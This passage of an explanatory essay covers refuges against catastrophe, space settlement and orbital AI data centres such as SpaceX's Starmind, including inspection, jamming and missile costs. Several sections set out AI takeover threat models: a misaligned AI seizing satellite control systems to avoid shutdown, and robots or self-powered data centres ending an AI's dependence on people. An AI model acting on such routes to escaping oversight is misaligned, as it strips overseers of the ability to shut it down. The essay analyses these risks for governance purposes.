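Space does have some advantages in isolation. Sandberg notes that a long voyage is a natural quarantine and that an enemy would need interplanetary weapons. He thinks a habitat on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages as one on Mars. The comparison looks roughly like this:

| Disaster | Sealed refuge on Earth | Independent settlement on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Survives if it closes in time | Survives unless a ship brings the disease |
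| Nuclear war | Probably survives if nobody targets it | Probably survives |
| Very large asteroid | Might survive deep underground | Survives |
| Takeover by an indifferent AI | Might survive until the AI wants the land | Might survive for longer |
| Takeover by an AI that wants everything | Dies | Dies later |

Nick D and Rob S thought the refuge would survive nearly anything that an off-world colony could, and named rogue AI as one of the exceptions. That implies a colony could survive a rogue AI, but Mars would offer protection only against an AI that stayed on Earth.

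Refuges are much more useful for disasters in which AI helps people do harm but doesn't take over. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a contagious disease that spreads for weeks without symptoms. If a share *q* of the population is already infected when 100 people enter a refuge, the chance that none of them carries the disease is

(1 − *q*)^100

A group of 100 randomly chosen people has a 99% chance of including no one infected if one person in 10,000 is infected, but only a 37% chance if one in 100 is. If infections double every three days, they rise from the first level to the second in about 20 days. A refuge should therefore always have people inside instead of waiting for an alarm, and new arrivals should spend several weeks in quarantine. After a war, a refuge would mainly need food, because smoke in the upper atmosphere could ruin harvests for years.

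Most pandemics and wars would leave survivors even if there were no refuges. A disease that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million, many of them on islands or in remote villages. Refuges would be decisive only in the rare cases that would otherwise kill nearly everyone or leave too few people with the skills to rebuild. Respirators and clean air would save far more lives in the likelier cases, so they are the better things to buy first. Refuges are worth adding because they might also work against a disaster nobody has thought of.

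### Could settlement start new wars?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, thinks expanding into space would add to the danger. He compares a settled solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Long distances would give some protection at first, but he expects weapons to overcome it. Giant lasers could eventually strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as a missile now crosses the Earth. Asteroid defences could also become weapons, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet may also be able to push one towards it.

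The philosopher Émile Torres extends this to settlements around other stars. Settlers on different worlds would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, with different minds and values. Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of one another. Torres thinks no ruler could keep the peace over such distances, so the result would be endless conflict and enormous suffering.

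The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Messages reach Mars in minutes, so a settlement there need not drift away from Earth any more than distant countries do. Between the stars, an attacker would have to carry an army's supplies for years or centuries while the defender fought at home, and could exploit billions of undefended stars instead. Ćirković also rejects some of the weapons Torres imagines, such as one that pulls the Milky Way's stars apart, which would take at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. He also argues that if diversity itself leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth.

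Ćirković is convincing about wars between roughly equal human societies, but he makes an exception for a huge imbalance in technology, which he thinks unlikely between human factions. A superintelligence attacking a human settlement would have that kind of advantage. He also expects future beings to leave behind the aggression that evolution gave people, but an AI without that aggression can still have a reason to fight if someone else is using resources it wants.

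Forrest Landry, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that the cultures and technologies of Earth and Mars would diverge over hundreds of years, until people on each planet no longer knew what weapons the other had. They would know only that the other side might be able to destroy them without warning. Landry concludes that one side would certainly strike first.

"Certainly" is much too strong. Britain and Australia were once months apart by ship, and the distance did not lead them to war. People could move between Earth and Mars, and the two governments could exchange weapons inspectors. A third settlement might punish an attacker. Slow weapons would also give the victim time to retaliate, which removes much of the benefit of striking first. Landry's argument is more worrying if weapons are too fast to allow that time, because each side might then attack for fear of losing its chance.

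Distance could also make AI harder to control. Suppose that each of two isolated worlds has an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, which then spreads to the other. The chance that both worlds fall is now

1 − (1 − 0.1)^2 = 19%

instead of 10% for Earth alone. With ten such worlds it would be 65%. For disasters that stay where they start, more worlds make humanity safer, but for one that spreads, they give it more places to start. A small outpost without chip factories adds almost nothing to this risk. A city of a million people that could make its own computers would add much more, and inspectors from Earth might have to wait up to 26 months for a launch window to find out what it was building.

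## Which technologies would strengthen AI or loosen control over it?

The rockets SpaceX is building to take settlers to Mars can also carry data centres. A settlement on Mars would come too late to protect anyone from a hostile AI in the next few decades, but large amounts of computing hardware could reach orbit in the 2030s.

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Scientific American reported. SpaceX had just asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, a project it calls Starmind. The FCC agreed in November. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by 2033, half of them by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Days after the approval, Nvidia announced a computer it is designing with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall (2026), in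 *The heart of Starmind*).

### When would orbit be cheaper than the ground?

A data centre in orbit would save mainly on electricity. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so its solar panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth. The operator would also need no land, grid connection or local building permit, but would have to pay to launch everything.

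Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing for five years. It assumes the same $25.6 billion of computing equipment everywhere:

| | Total cost | Cost without computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, using the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
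| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, and that price would have to fall about 15-fold before computing in orbit cost roughly the same as on the ground. Even if launch cost $50 per kilogram and the equipment were much lighter, computing in orbit would be only about 18% cheaper in the model than the best option on the ground, because the chips cost the same in both places.

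Technicians on Earth replace chips that fail, but nobody can do that in orbit yet. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing each year, so the share still working after *t* years is

0.91^*t*

This is about 62% after five years. The true rate in orbit is unknown.

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, is much more pessimistic. It puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt, excluding chips, at $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Even at a launch price of $1 per kilogram, the orbital cost would still be $58.9 billion. The estimate is based on SpaceX's present internet satellites and assumes that they spend only 60% of their time in sunlight. Satellites designed for computing, in a sunnier orbit, should cost less per unit of power. But Forethought's lower figures depend on SpaceX making cheap satellites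 as well as cheap rockets.

In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Tokos (2026) doubts that operators could cool large data centres in space. With no air to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. By Forethought's figures, radiators of that size could get rid of about 125 megawatts at 20°C, and a constellation would divide them among many satellites. Cooling therefore looks manageable, though nobody has flown such light radiators at this scale. Tokos also mentions maintenance and collisions, which may be harder to deal with.

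Musk said in February that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, according to Fortune (2026). But SpaceX itself warned investors in a filing that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

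### Is Starship on schedule?

The price of a launch depends mostly on how often SpaceX can reuse each Starship. Forethought assumes a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If it flew once, carrying 200 tonnes, the launch would cost about $475 per kilogram. If both halves of the rocket flew ten times, carrying 150 tonnes each time, each launch would cost about $93 per kilogram.

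When Forethought published its model in May 2026, SpaceX had caught and reflown Starship's lower half, the booster, but had never recovered the upper half, the ship. Starship first reached orbit that September, on its 14th test flight (AFP's *SpaceX puts Starship megarocket in orbit for first time* (2026)), and released new Starlink internet satellites (Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026)). On 14 November, the launch tower caught a ship returning from orbit, though the booster came down in the sea (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026)). SpaceX still has to show that it can refly ships repeatedly without expensive repairs to their heat shields.

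In Forethought's fast scenario, where Starship is reusable by 2027, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is in orbit by the end of 2030. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031, when there might already be 100 gigawatts on the ground. Overall, Forethought expects that orbit will not have a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but could receive much of the new computing built in the 2030s. US regulators would have to allow more Starship launches than the current 145 a year, which are enough for about half a gigawatt. A million satellites that each lasted five years would also need 200,000 replacements a year, about 80 times the number of Starlink satellites launched in 2025.

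If the critical period begins in 2027 or 2028, hardly any of the AI involved will be in orbit. Orbital data centres matter much more if governments agree to a long pause in AI development, because governments would then have to enforce it in space as well.

### Could governments inspect a satellite or switch it off?

Governments would still have some legal control over AI data centres in orbit. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for satellites that their companies launch. The United States would therefore have to authorise and supervise SpaceX's satellites, and an American court could give orders to the company's managers on the ground. *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), an opinion piece, overstates the legal problem when it argues that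 governments could not easily inspect, sanction or shut down AI in orbit.

Other governments would have less control. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026) describes the law as a grey zone, because the treaty has no explicit rules about data and many laws depend on the country where data is stored. A European regulator could not seize a server on an American satellite. Companies might also look for a launching state with weak rules, much as shipowners register ships in lenient countries.

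Inspectors could not visit a satellite after launch, but they could count its chips beforehand, and nobody could secretly add more without another spacecraft. Inspectors could also estimate the satellite's maximum power from the area of its solar panels. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, and Forethought assumes that panels convert 20% of it. A satellite with 500 square metres of panels could generate at most about 136 kilowatts, enough for roughly 100 current AI chips. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), the Starmind satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, so other countries could easily track them. Putting data centres in orbit may make it easier to measure how much computing a company has, but harder to check how the company uses it.

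Shutting down the satellites is a more serious problem. A government can cut the power to a building, but a satellite generates its own power. The government would have to order the operator to switch it off, which would fail if a misaligned AI had taken over the operator's control systems. Jamming the radio links might work for a while. Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 blocked more than 80% of the traffic at its peak, but SpaceX adapted and reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas.

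Missiles could destroy individual satellites, but they cost tens of millions of dollars each. At $20 million per missile, destroying 1,000 satellites would cost $20 billion, and the debris would endanger everyone else's satellites. Forethought thinks the owner of a large constellation could probably replace satellites faster than an attacker could destroy them. Blocking the replacements would be cheaper. Without them, the constellation would lose computing capacity every year and be mostly worn out after about five years, which is fast enough to enforce a treaty but far too slow to stop an AI takeover.

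Orbital data centres would also make a model's weights harder to steal, because thieves and disloyal employees could not reach the hardware. Hackers could still attack the ground stations or tamper with the satellites before launch.

### How much power would SpaceX have?

SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. It also owns xAI, a leading AI company, and Musk controls SpaceX's shareholder votes and the election of its board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If orbit became the cheapest place for AI, SpaceX could give xAI priority on its rockets and set the launch prices that xAI's rivals paid. Tokos notes that Anthropic's partnership with SpaceX includes an interest in orbital data centres, and that Google was discussing a partnership. LaRivee and Petit want the US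 government to review whether SpaceX is becoming a monopoly that national defence depends on.

Competitors to SpaceX in orbital computing are emerging slowly. The startup Cowboy Space plans to launch its own rocket for orbital data centres in late 2028 (Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*). China has already run an AI model on a group of 12 satellites, but Forethought doesn't expect China's largest planned rocket to fly before 2030. Until SpaceX has a close rival, the US government could control most orbital computing by regulating that one company. This would help only if the government were willing to restrain a company its own space programme depends on.

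### Faster chips

Better chips let a developer train a larger model, or run more copies of one, with the same money and electricity. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar was growing by about 30% a year. It also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use had grown by about 130% a year since 2019. Most of that growth therefore came from buying more chips. At those rates, total computing power would grow about 64-fold in five years, or about 17-fold if chips stopped improving but companies kept increasing their spending at the same pace.

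Chips are probably the most important physical limit on AI. Forethought expects that by the time Starship can launch large data centres, the supply of chips may be a tighter limit than the supply of rockets. More efficient chips would also weaken the methods of verification that rely on counting hardware, because a dangerous model would fit into a smaller building. They would not free an AI from people, since chip factories need thousands of skilled workers and suppliers. (Quantum computers are mainly a danger to encryption.)

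### Abundant energy

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity when Vale wrote in April 2026, and their consumption was growing by 12% a year. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre may wait up to five years for a grid connection. Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power, as xAI did to open its Memphis data centre in 122 days, but gas turbines now have long waiting lists too.

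Cheap energy would speed up construction more than it would reduce costs. In Forethought's grid scenario, everything except the computing equipment accounts for $12 billion of the $37.6 billion cost, so even free electricity would save less than a third. New power stations would therefore help AI developers most when they had chips but not enough electricity to run them.

An AI's power source also affects how much it needs people. Solar panels with batteries can run for years with little attention, whereas a gas power station needs fuel and staff. A data centre with its own solar farm would be harder for a government to disconnect, although soldiers could still cut the cables.

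### Capable robots

Better robots would loosen human control over AI more than they would add to its computing power. At present, a misaligned AI would need people to keep its electricity on and replace broken chips. Enough versatile robots would remove that dependence, and with it one of the AI's strongest reasons to keep people alive.

The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, but most factory robots repeat a few fixed movements. Humanoid robots are starting to do useful work. In November 2025, the company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Loading parts was a single, repetitive task in a building designed for it, which is much easier than repairing a power station.

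The number of robots might grow quickly once they were good enough. Suppose an AI needed ten million of them to run the mines, factories and power stations it relied on. If manufacturers built one million in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass ten million in the fourth year. If they built 250,000 in the first quarter, and robots could build more robot factories so that production doubled every quarter, the total would pass ten million in the second year. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that people might have little time to react between the first really capable robots and an economy that could run without human workers. Robots would also make automated biology laboratories more dangerous.

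### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, would build objects by putting molecules exactly where a design called for them. It might produce computers far better than today's and machines that could copy themselves from common materials. An AI with this technology would not need chip factories or human workers, so molecular manufacturing would remove more limits on AI than any other technology discussed here.

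Self-copying is essential because atoms are so small. A machine that placed a million carbon atoms every second would take about 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Trillions of machines would have to work together, and the only practical way to make that many would be for them to build each other.

The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he was not proposing such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. Cells do show that something similar is possible, but they work in water with a limited set of materials and are far from being general-purpose factories.

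Progress on molecular machines has been slow. In 2017, David Leigh's team at the University of Manchester reported a machine of about 150 atoms that could make any one of four products, depending on the chemical signals it received. AI has since made it much easier to design new proteins, including some that speed up chemical reactions. That may lead to better molecular machines, but nobody is close to building one that can copy itself and make whatever its designers choose. Such a machine will probably arrive before superintelligence only if AI progress is slow or governments pause it for a long time. Otherwise, a superintelligence might develop it.

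### Could unused computing make progress more sudden?

Suppose that governments pause the training of new models but chip factories keep working. When the pause ends, or somebody finds a much better training method, developers will have far more computing than they had before. This is called a hardware overhang. If one copy of an AI researcher needs *c* chips and the world has *H*, the number of copies that could run at once is

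*H*/*c*

If total computing grew by 130% a year, an AI method discovered five years later could start with 64 times as many copies. People would then have less chance to learn from weaker versions before having to deal with a very powerful one.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues trained an image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate on a standard test was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. The cards were already on sale, so other researchers could quickly copy the method.

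Sam Altman of OpenAI used this argument in 2023 to support building AGI early. He wrote that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip factories, which would make any overhang larger.

The main objection is that companies buy chips to use immediately, so unused chips don't pile up until somebody has a good idea. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train bigger models. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to new methods, so extra computing power may bring advances sooner and in smaller steps. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies in 2023 and found no good examples.

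This objection is convincing for an ordinary market but weaker for a pause. If companies could still run their existing models during the pause, they would keep buying chips to serve customers, and could use many of those chips for training when it ended. Forethought expects early orbital data centres to be used mainly for running models, because the links between satellites are too slow for training the largest ones. These data centres could still run huge numbers of copies of a model trained on the ground. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid most of the overhang.

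### Would slowing one technology help?

Slowing a technology only holds AI back if that technology is scarce. Let *C* be the amount of computing for which developers have chips, and let *G* and *O* be the amounts they can power on the ground and in orbit. The computing they can use is

min(*C*, *G* + *O*)

If AI companies have enough chips to use 100 gigawatts but only 80 gigawatts of power on the ground, satellites with another 10 gigawatts raise the total they can use from 80 to 90. If they have chips for only 80, the satellites add nothing. Delaying Starship would therefore do little to slow AI while companies can still build on the ground. A developer that can't get a grid connection can buy gas turbines, solar panels and batteries instead.

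Chips are harder to replace because few companies can make the most advanced ones or the equipment for them. Better software is a partial substitute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips in a little over two years, although the shortage would probably slow their research too. Limiting chips would still delay AI more reliably than limiting rockets or power stations.

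Slowing any of these technologies would also deprive people of large benefits outside AI. Cheap rockets can launch telescopes that look for dangerous asteroids and satellites that help to verify treaties. Abundant clean energy would reduce pollution and poverty. Robots could do dangerous jobs and help old people to stay in their own homes, and better chips improve everything from phones to medical scanners. Restricting how AI developers use these technologies would sacrifice far less. For example, the FCC could require inspectors to count the chips in each Starmind satellite before launch, and require each satellite to have a lock like the one Buterin proposes for AI chips, with the US government sending the signatures. These rules would not affect internet and weather satellites.
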